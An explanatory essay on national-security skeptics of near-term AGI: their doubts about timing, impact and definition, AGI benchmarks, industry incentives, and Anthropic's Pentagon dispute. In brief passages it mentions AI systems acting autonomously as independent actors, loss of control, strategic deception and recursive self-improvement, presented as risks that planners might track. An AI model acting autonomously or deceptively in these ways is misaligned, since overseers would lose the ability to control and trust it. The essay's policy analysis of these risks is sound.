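# National security skeptics of near-term AGI and their arguments

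## Who are the skeptics, and what do they doubt?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning a supply route. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Neither term has a settled definition, and some writers conflate the two. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) uses "AGI" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain, which most others would call superintelligence.

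Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three beliefs about AGI that spread through US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that it would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The imminence view is the belief that AGI is likely within a few years and should shape security policy now.

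A loose group of former defense officials, scholars and commentators disputes this view, though not all of them dispute the same part. Timing skeptics doubt that AGI will arrive soon. Impact skeptics doubt that AGI, whenever it arrives, would settle wars or the balance of power. Concept skeptics think AGI is too vague an idea to plan around. A person can hold one of these doubts without the others. Someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still think that nuclear weapons would preserve the balance among the great powers, while someone else can think AGI is forty years off but will be decisive when it comes. A run of impressive new models is strong evidence against timing skepticism, but hardly any evidence against doubts about ammunition stocks or the politics of occupation.

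### The Pentagon and Congress before 2024

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering asked JASON, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a scientific advisory panel, a set of questions about AGI. The sponsors were hopeful. They wrote that existing robots did reasonably well in narrow, structured settings but badly in open and uncertain ones, and that the way to build versatile machines was to develop the science base for AGI.

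In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the Pentagon advisers known as JASON described AGI as a research area, small in people and money, that sought machines able to perform any task a human might do. They called its visibility among futurists, science fiction writers and the public "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". They found that AI had made enormous progress, but one domain at a time, and that researchers had generally not made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way. Self-driving cars could do some reasoning and planning in large, partly unknown settings, but the advisers thought this was not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence. Methods for checking that an AI agent would do what its owners wanted were immature. JASON recommended that the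 Pentagon keep its AGI research portfolio "modest" and give significant support to AI that augments human performance.

This was mostly a doubt about timing. The advisers thought it self-evident that AGI would matter to the department if the field advanced significantly. Their one conceptual point, made in passing, was that each success in AI shifts the boundary between existing AI and the hoped-for AGI. Their view of timing depended on their assessment of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. JASON saw a revolution under way in deep learning but thought it might affect AGI only modestly, whereas advocates in Washington later based their case for imminent AGI almost entirely on deep learning.

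The House Armed Services subcommittee that covers cyber and information technology discussed AGI timelines at a hearing on 18 July 2023. Its leaders had talked with Elon Musk the week before. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the witnesses that Musk had put AGI five to six years away, said he found the timeline surprising, and asked for theirs. They gave three rather different replies, according to the transcript, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024).

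Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and the Pentagon, called AGI "an ill-defined concept". He said that current systems had trouble with basic math and that AGI should not meaningfully affect how the country pursued economic or military leadership. He thought talk of timelines was often a way to distract from the work at hand, and he gave no date himself. Klon Kitchen, a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the five-year timeline "aspirational" and expected a series of more agile and more broadly useful models instead. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, global AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, agreed that the timeline was aspirational and said that AGI would "obviously" not come in five years. She added that the field was heading in that direction and should invest in safeguards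 along the way.

Fox News reported in *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI* that all three witnesses expected AGI later than Musk did. That is accurate for Kitchen and Mahmoudian, but Wang objected to the question itself, which makes him a concept skeptic. He did not doubt AI's military importance. Earlier that morning he had compared its likely impact to that of nuclear weapons, and Kitchen had agreed. Wang also had a commercial interest in the investments he urged instead, since military data and testing were both lines of business for Scale.

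The exchange lasted a few minutes in a hearing mostly about data, procurement and China. No witness explained how to estimate a date, so the exchange is better evidence of what informed people in Washington found reasonable in 2023 than of when AGI will come. Musk's window ends in 2028 or 2029.

### The case the skeptics answer

The best-known statement of the imminence view came a year later, on 4 June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) sets out its argument in order to attack it. Aschenbrenner likens OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high schooler. If developers increase computing power by as many orders of magnitude again, he reasons, their models should reach the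 level of a top graduate student and then pass it. Better prompting and access to tools such as the internet, which he calls "unhobbling", should add to the gain. By about 2027, AI systems could then do the work of AI researchers, which would speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence before the end of the decade. Either the United States or China would get there first and hold "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

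Congress and its advisory bodies soon used similar language. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two of the skeptics, collected examples in "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", a 2025 essay that Vandenbroeck reposted. The bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued in its 2024 report that the United States needed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction put AGI one to three years away. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee.

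Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the research organization RAND, gave senators a more careful version in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. He saw five problems:

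- AGI might suddenly give its first owner a "wonder weapon", for instance in cyberwar.
- It might shift the balance of power as militaries adopted it at scale.
- It might coach non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- It might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs.
- The race to build it might set off the conflict that each side hoped to deter.

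Mitre attached no probability to any of these. He asked the government to learn the state of the technology, let military operators experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. A timing skeptic can answer Aschenbrenner's forecast by showing that AGI by 2027 is unlikely, but that is not enough to answer Mitre, because a contingency plan can be worth writing even at odds of one in ten.

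Zweibelson goes further than any of them. He expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and, when it does, to disrupt strategy immediately and totally. He calls people who disagree "boomers" and thinks that in 2026 they are fewer than before but still powerful and popular. The label covers both people who expect a shortage of data or some other limit to stall AI progress and people who believe new technology changes the character of war but never its nature. These are separate beliefs, so refuting one doesn't necessarily refute the other.

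### How the doubts come apart

Kannegieter doubts the timeline in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness." He finds four "leaps of faith" in it: that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high schooler, that models can reason, that developers will not run short of good training data, and that researchers will eliminate hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. He objects to the high schooler comparison because models and people fail at different things. Unlike a teenager, a model can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it may also invent court cases for a legal brief. He argues that placing both on one scale of intelligence hides important weaknesses. He does not think any of the obstacles are inherently unsolvable, but he expects them to require new tools and more years than Aschenbrenner allows.

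The timeline matters to Kannegieter because a government could use the prospect of AGI in three years to justify nationalizing the laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers or banning some large models outright. Ten more years would leave time for safety research and for building trust with rivals. He says little about whether AGI would decide a war, and he agrees with Aschenbrenner that the world is not ready for AGI. His list is specific to the models of mid-2024, so anyone can check it against later models, which could strengthen or weaken his case.

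Alex Weisiger, an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania who studies international security, denies that AGI would let the first country to have it impose its will. He says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is in the near term, so in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) he supposes that someone builds it and that it makes better and faster decisions than people do. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose in war, because enemies avoid being predictable, and that the best route through a prepared defense would still involve heavy losses. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a great power's core interests. Victory on the battlefield would not deliver political control, which the United States failed to get in Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of force. Weisiger does expect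 military gains from AGI, most plausibly in cyberwar.

New benchmark results don't weaken this kind of argument, because it allows for superior machine intelligence from the start. To answer it, a critic has to explain how that intelligence would deal with a computer that has no network connection, or a missile that nobody can find.

Jon Lindsay, an associate professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who works on cybersecurity and international affairs, doubts the timelines for AGI, its predicted military impact and the concept itself. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that AI can help armies observe and act, but that the judgment connecting the two, with its goals and values, remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. More automation would therefore make armies depend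 more on people. He also complains that definitions of AGI range from human-level ability to a new form of life, and that forecasters promise both order and chaos, a contradiction from which any conclusion can follow.

Some of these doubts are stronger than others. Lindsay's near-zero figure applies to a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He grants that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, so his figure should not much reassure a planner who worries about a system that is merely better than most programmers and analysts. His confidence about timing is also in tension with his complaint that nobody knows what AGI means, since any such figure requires a definition. His deeper reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". That is a serious objection to letting a machine decide what a war is for.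 It is a weaker objection to AGI defined by performance, because a system that cares about nothing might still write code or plan a raid as well as an officer who does care.

### Officials, academics and commentators

Three of the skeptics have held policy posts in the Pentagon. Horowitz was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities under President Biden, and Kahn was a policy adviser in the same office. He then returned to the University of Pennsylvania, and she went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a 2025 essay, they argue that Washington should focus on practical investments and the rapid adoption of AI, and should not base its policy on a race for "something that might not exist".

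Colin Kahl held the most senior post of the three, as under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023, and later moved to Stanford. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he criticizes the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, which presented AI as a contest in which the country that achieves dominance gains overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Kahl calls this premise misleading because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. His doubt is about impact, so it would stand even if AGI arrived next year, provided that the race has no single finish line.

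Kahl also wrote *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* with Mitre, whose testimony helped bring AGI's dangers to the Senate's attention. They call the story of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete" and count at least five races with China, including the races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the wider economy. Mitre doesn't fit neatly among either the believers or the skeptics, because he takes AGI seriously enough to plan for it but denies that reaching the frontier first would be enough to win.

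Lindsay and Weisiger are academics, and Lindsay also served in the Navy. Sebastian Elbaum is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who studies how to make software dependable, and Jonathan Panter is a political scientist and former Navy surface warfare officer. Their expertise is more relevant to how AI behaves in the field than to when AGI will arrive. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and author who is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, only partly fits the group. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, an episode of the Council podcast he hosts, he argues that American policymakers' aims of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive conflict with each other, which could be true whenever AGI arrives.

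The skeptics are also less independent of one another than they may seem. Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, published Weisiger's and Lindsay's essays on the same day in November 2025, when Horowitz was its director.

A former official has watched the Pentagon buy and field new technology, and a scholar of war knows how seldom one invention has settled a conflict between strong states, but neither has special insight into what the next AI model will do. Kannegieter, who published his essay in the national security outlet Lawfare, admits that he has no inside information from the AI companies. He allows that they might be withholding breakthroughs that would answer all his objections, and writes that they should publish them if so.

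## Is AGI defined well enough to plan around?

Alexandr Wang called AGI ill-defined but gave no examples. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) cites two definitions from OpenAI alone. The company's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

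Senator Rounds's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), uses a broader definition. It covers systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and excludes narrow systems designed for specific tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs AI tests, defines AGI by the ability to learn. A system would qualify if it could "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

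These definitions can give different answers about the same machine. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay published in AI Snake Oil after OpenAI released its o3 model, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a good test case. They imagine a future system with o3's design that is far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it downloads and runs code whenever a task calls for it. Asked to play chess, it fetches a chess engine and beats any human. But it learns nothing lasting from experience. If one user helps it work out how to write code with an unfamiliar software library, later users have to give it the same help until the developer retrains it.

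| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? |
|---|---|
| Matches people on most cognitive tasks (Rounds's bill) | Probably yes, if testers score it task by task |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Probably not, because it keeps no new skill until its developer retrains it |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Nobody could tell at release, because the answer depends partly on which work people let it do |
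| Generates $100 billion in profit (Microsoft and OpenAI) | Depends on prices, costs and customers |

The profit test is the strangest of these as a measure of intelligence, because a company could pass it by selling a mediocre system to many people or fail it by giving a brilliant one away. But it is the only one an accountant could apply, which is presumably why two companies preferred it for their contract.

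### The definition Congress dropped

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defense policy. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act created a Pentagon steering committee to study advanced AI, and it uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. Its closing list of definitions includes "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the act defined AGI in the same words as Rounds's bill.

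Readers then had to find a definition elsewhere. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's, under which AGI would match or exceed people across *any* task. A model that excelled at nearly everything but failed at one kind of spatial puzzle would be AGI under Rounds's wording ("most") but not under IBM's ("any").

The act does give the committee another threshold, since its policy must cover systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems". That threshold depends on the date "existing" refers to. If it is December 2025, when the act became law, some models released since then already exceed the threshold. If it is the day the committee meets, no existing system can ever qualify.

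None of this matters much to a committee writing a study, because its members can choose a working definition and state it. It matters more in other planning jobs. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from the advocacy group With Honor, includes one to add an assessment of progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. An analyst writing that assessment every year would need something to measure. A Chinese model that passed a wide range of professional exams but had few paying users would be major progress under Rounds's definition and very little under the profit test, so two analysts could report opposite trends from the same evidence.

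The lack of a clear definition also makes AGI hard to budget and contract for. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a "Manhattan Project for AGI" partly because nobody could tell when the project had reached its goal or how much more money it needed. A contracting officer could not reject a delivery for falling short of AGI unless the contract included a test for it. A treaty would be harder still, since each government would have a reason to interpret the term so that it excluded its own systems, and inspectors would have no agreed standard to check against.

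Skeptics can make too much of this, though, because Congress leaves many things undefined. Section 1533 of the same act tells the Pentagon to assess the AI models it already uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the section sets no substantive performance thresholds and leaves terms such as "governance structures" open to interpretation. They find this partly understandable, since standards written into law can quickly go out of date, but they expect it to make the Pentagon's progress harder for Congress to judge. A vague statute therefore doesn't prove that the idea behind it is unworkable, since an agency can often supply the missing definition later.

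### Why a better definition might not help

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI can be defined well enough to plan around. They start with the usual comparison, the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it had an immediate effect on the war and then on the world order. They expect AGI to have neither property. They argue that no particular level of capability has special significance, so there is no event to observe, and that the effects of a new AI system depend on what people later build with it, who adopts it, and how much freedom they give it.

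They sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each:

- Some definitions concern a system's impact on the world, as OpenAI's charter does. Narayanan and Kapoor think impact is the right thing to care about, but it isn't a property of the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people. Nobody can settle that in a laboratory on the day of release.
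- Others concern what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers have no good way to observe this. They fall back on behavior, as in the Turing test, and then find that they can build machines that pass without the inner qualities they were looking for.
- The most common kind concerns behavior in controlled tests. These are easy to apply, but developers can improve their scores without making a system more useful outside the test.

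Some skeptics conclude that people could identify AGI only after its effects had spread. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give a government no guidance on what to do.

This is a good argument against treating AGI as a finish line, but it doesn't show that the underlying capabilities are far off or unimportant. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, makes this objection using Narayanan's own forecasts. In an interview, he described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The post's author finds it hard to imagine how such systems would not be AGI or something very close to it.

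The argument also applies better to economies than to wars. An AI system changes national productivity only after thousands of firms have reorganized around it, so a laboratory test predicts its economic effect poorly. A cyberattack needs only one capable system and one user willing to deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that capability is different from power, and that people can decide how much power to give an AI. That is reassuring about a country's own systems, but the Pentagon can't decide how much autonomy a rival gives to its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they have not analyzed military AI, so defense skeptics who borrow their argument need to supply that analysis themselves.

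### Planning by capability

Planners can avoid the problem of defining AGI by planning around specific capabilities instead. Mitre's question about a million top programmers specifies a skill, a standard and a quantity. It doesn't depend on his definition of AGI, human-level or better intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which is as loose as other definitions. His "wonder weapon" is also defined by a specific capability. It is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defenses that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back. A government could watch for that capability in a model whether or not the model was good at anything else.

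AI companies already plan in roughly this way. Several publish preparedness frameworks or scaling policies that name capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to learn from these documents. In August 2025 Representative Moolenaar of Michigan offered the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), which would have required officials to review them. He also proposed defining "advanced artificial intelligence" to include frontier systems that match human experts in key areas, such as cyber offense and military strategy.

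Representative Harrigan of North Carolina went further in June 2026 with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would have the Pentagon write its own definitions for "tiers" of AGI and use them to guide intelligence collection and procurement. The definitions would emphasize the capabilities that matter most for national security, including strategic deception and research that produces more powerful AI. Harrigan also kept a general definition of AGI as expert-level performance across a wide variety of domains.

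A model that hacked better than any human but was poor at biology and persuasion would seem to meet Moolenaar's definition but probably not Harrigan's. Moolenaar's is the safer basis for a warning, because a dangerous skill could arrive well before general ability does.

This approach concedes Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the term AGI. Once a planner has a list of capabilities and a test for each, calling the whole list AGI adds nothing, and even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the term isn't very useful. But the list also gives governments a reason not to ignore what AI companies announce. They may not need to act on a bare declaration of AGI, but they would need to do a lot if a company credibly announced that a model could break into most hospital networks. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, because they support early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement,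 in which AI systems train ever more capable successors. They add that this could arrive well before or well after AGI, which is a reason to watch for the capability rather than the label.

Thresholds bring back the problem with benchmarks, because someone has to turn "as capable as the top 1 percent of programmers" into a test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of his work with Kapoor, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't reveal whether products built on it are useful. That should worry an army buying logistics software more than a cyber defense agency, which can start patching networks based on an imperfect test and lose little if the alarm is false.

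A list of separate skills can also miss what a system can do by combining them. A system slightly below expert level in chemistry, purchasing, programming and persuasion might cross none of the thresholds and still help someone carry out a plot from start to finish. This is probably the best reason to keep some notion of general ability, though tests of whole operations would capture that ability better than the term AGI does.

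### What GPT-6 Astra's two scores mean

In September 2026, one model produced two very different results on a test with AGI in its name. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had introduced the test in March. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a series of moves. People could solve every game, unlike the leading AI models.

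OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. This harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed. Astra's features preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and at least 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness.

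Buntz (2026) reported both results in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. At the top of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the 99.9 percent figure and presented the benchmark as saturated, meaning that almost nothing was left to gain on it. The page also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels.

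ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so this was not another case of the shifting boundary that JASON described in 2017. It had also expected models to go on needing more exploration than people even when they solved a game, but Astra needed less.

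Either score is defensible. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

A planner who had written "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" into a requirement without naming the harness would now face a dispute over whether it had been met. The right score to use depends on the job. An analyst tracking whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones needs the Standard score, because it holds the setup constant. Estimates of what an enemy could do with a model like Astra should use the higher score, since an enemy would use whatever setup worked best.

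## Do AI companies inflate their claims to win contracts and favor?

OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to put Astra's higher score at the top of its launch page. Many skeptics suspect something larger, which is that AI companies talk up AGI because a government that believes in it will treat them well. This is a causal claim with four parts, and each part needs its own evidence:

- Companies gain when officials see them as the builders of a decisive technology. The gains might be contracts, helpful export rules, quick energy permits or lighter regulation, and they would have to be large enough to matter to the companies.
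- Companies therefore claim more than they believe or can support. Internal documents that contradict a public forecast would confirm this. Claims that change with the audience would be weaker evidence.
- Officials cannot easily check the claims. Agencies that bought models without independent testing would be evidence of this.
- Officials believe the claims and act on them. The best evidence would be a decision they would not otherwise have made, with a record of their reasons.

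### Promises and threats

Lindsay puts the suspicion in academic terms as securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that it gains priority, money or exemption from normal scrutiny. He says this happens in cybersecurity, his own field, where people play up catastrophic cyberwar over espionage, which is duller and much more common. He expects the same with AI because so many groups would gain from it. AI firms want to sell their products. Defense contractors and acquisition offices that are building AI weapons benefit from raising the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. AI firms also ask for safety regulation, which would benefit them by making it harder for newcomers to compete.

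He argues that visions of an AGI paradise and of an AGI apocalypse both help to sell AI. An investor may buy shares in a company that promises its AGI will cure diseases, and a defense ministry that hears the same AGI could overthrow a government may decide it needs one.

Lindsay accuses the companies of "bullshit" rather than lying. He uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech that aims to persuade without any interest in whether it is true. An email showing that a speaker privately believed otherwise could expose a lie, but someone who never cared about the truth would leave no such email, so failing to find one wouldn't settle the matter. This makes Lindsay's charge hard to prove. He argues mostly from incentives and doesn't trace any particular government decision to an inflated claim.

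The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" in policy debates, a milestone so abstract and absolute that it gets priority over every other goal. One of its examples is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers on the grounds that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change, so the best hope is to build the data centers and let AGI solve it. People who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fixes would work. The institute also argues that constant talk of AGI keeps money flowing into chips and computing, and that warnings of extinction do the same by making flawed systems look all-powerful.

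The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of AI as evidence that the companies exaggerate. Of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, while some in the industry were saying that it could be two years away. The companies were more optimistic than the field, but they could be sincere even if they are wrong. Their researchers see models before anyone else does, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it.

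### Selling the race with China

Transformer gives more concrete examples by tracking what companies told the government and what they asked for. The day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". A year earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and used the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

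The most damaging story dates from 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory. Citing the *New Yorker*, Transformer reports that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to match it. This closely matches the suspicion, since Altman asked for money based on a claim about a foreign program that few people could check. However, at least one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

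The Action Plan of 2025 later gave the industry much of what it wanted, including fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and quicker government purchasing. But belief in AGI can't have been essential to that. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports, and other senior officials also rejected it. Wang had told Congress in 2023 that AGI should not meaningfully affect American strategy, but he still promoted the race with China. The rivalry seems to have been persuasive enough without AGI, and perhaps personal ties and money were too. Several of Trump's AI officials came from the investment firms and companies that stood to benefit, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund.

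The link to AGI is stronger under President Biden. Transformer attributes his restrictions on selling advanced chips to China partly to the fear that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. But AI companies don't all have the same interest in these rules. Anthropic supported tighter controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called them misguided. Nvidia gains when officials doubt that AGI will be decisive, because they then have less reason to keep chips from China.

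Transformer also has a stake in this history, which it discloses. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the organizations Transformer describes as shaping the Biden administration's thinking.

### How much are the contracts worth?

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a $200 million agreement to develop prototypes, with an estimated completion date of July 2026, according to DefenseScoop. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each company's award is capped at $200 million. The office would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option on all four contracts, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M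 each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that this was not guaranteed.

The $200 million was little money for OpenAI, which reported $10 billion in annualized revenue that June and had raised $40 billion from investors in March. If the whole amount arrived within a year, it would have added 2 percent to OpenAI's revenue. The award was smaller still relative to the revenue of Google's parent company, which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising. The Pentagon's entire AI budget request for 2024, which Transformer puts at $1.8 billion, was less than a fifth of OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-2025. The motive of winning contracts fits defense technology firms better. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

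A small contract can still lead to larger ones. Anthropic's executives described the value of government business in court filings in 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) lists their estimates:

| What Anthropic said was at stake | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
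| Annual recurring revenue it expected from the whole public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million |
| Possible loss of 2026 revenue across the entire business | "Multiple billions" |

The last figure is so much larger because private customers were also getting worried. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. If these figures are roughly right, the government's goodwill was worth several times as much to Anthropic as its government contracts.

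However, Anthropic produced the figures to win a lawsuit. Days earlier, its chief executive had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. The two accounts are compatible, because Amodei was describing the legal reach of the designation and his executives were estimating how nervous customers would react. Still, Anthropic stressed to its customers that the harm was limited and to a judge that it was enormous, which is a mild case of a claim that changes with its audience.

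Policy is therefore a likelier motive than defense contracts, at least for the biggest companies. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that cumulative investment in US data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029. For a company building on that scale, a year's delay in connecting to the power grid could easily cost more than $200 million, the ceiling on a Pentagon award. The industry's political spending also suggests that policy matters more. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that raised over $100 million for pro-industry candidates.

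### Refusing the Pentagon

A company that wanted only contracts and favor would not have acted as Anthropic did in February 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. By his account, the Pentagon had already threatened to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems, label the company a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He therefore had a good idea of the likely consequences when he refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation within days.

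The courts have divided over it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled a designation unlawful, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the difference mattered because the law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public warnings about AI. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.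 The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

The cost to Anthropic is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. One of its reasons, Amodei wrote, was that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This bears more directly on whether Anthropic inflates its claims, because a company trying to exaggerate its product would be unlikely to volunteer that to its military customer. Many of the skeptics would agree with him. His statement doesn't show that Anthropic's forecasts are sound, since a company can be candid about its current models and far too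 hopeful about the next one.

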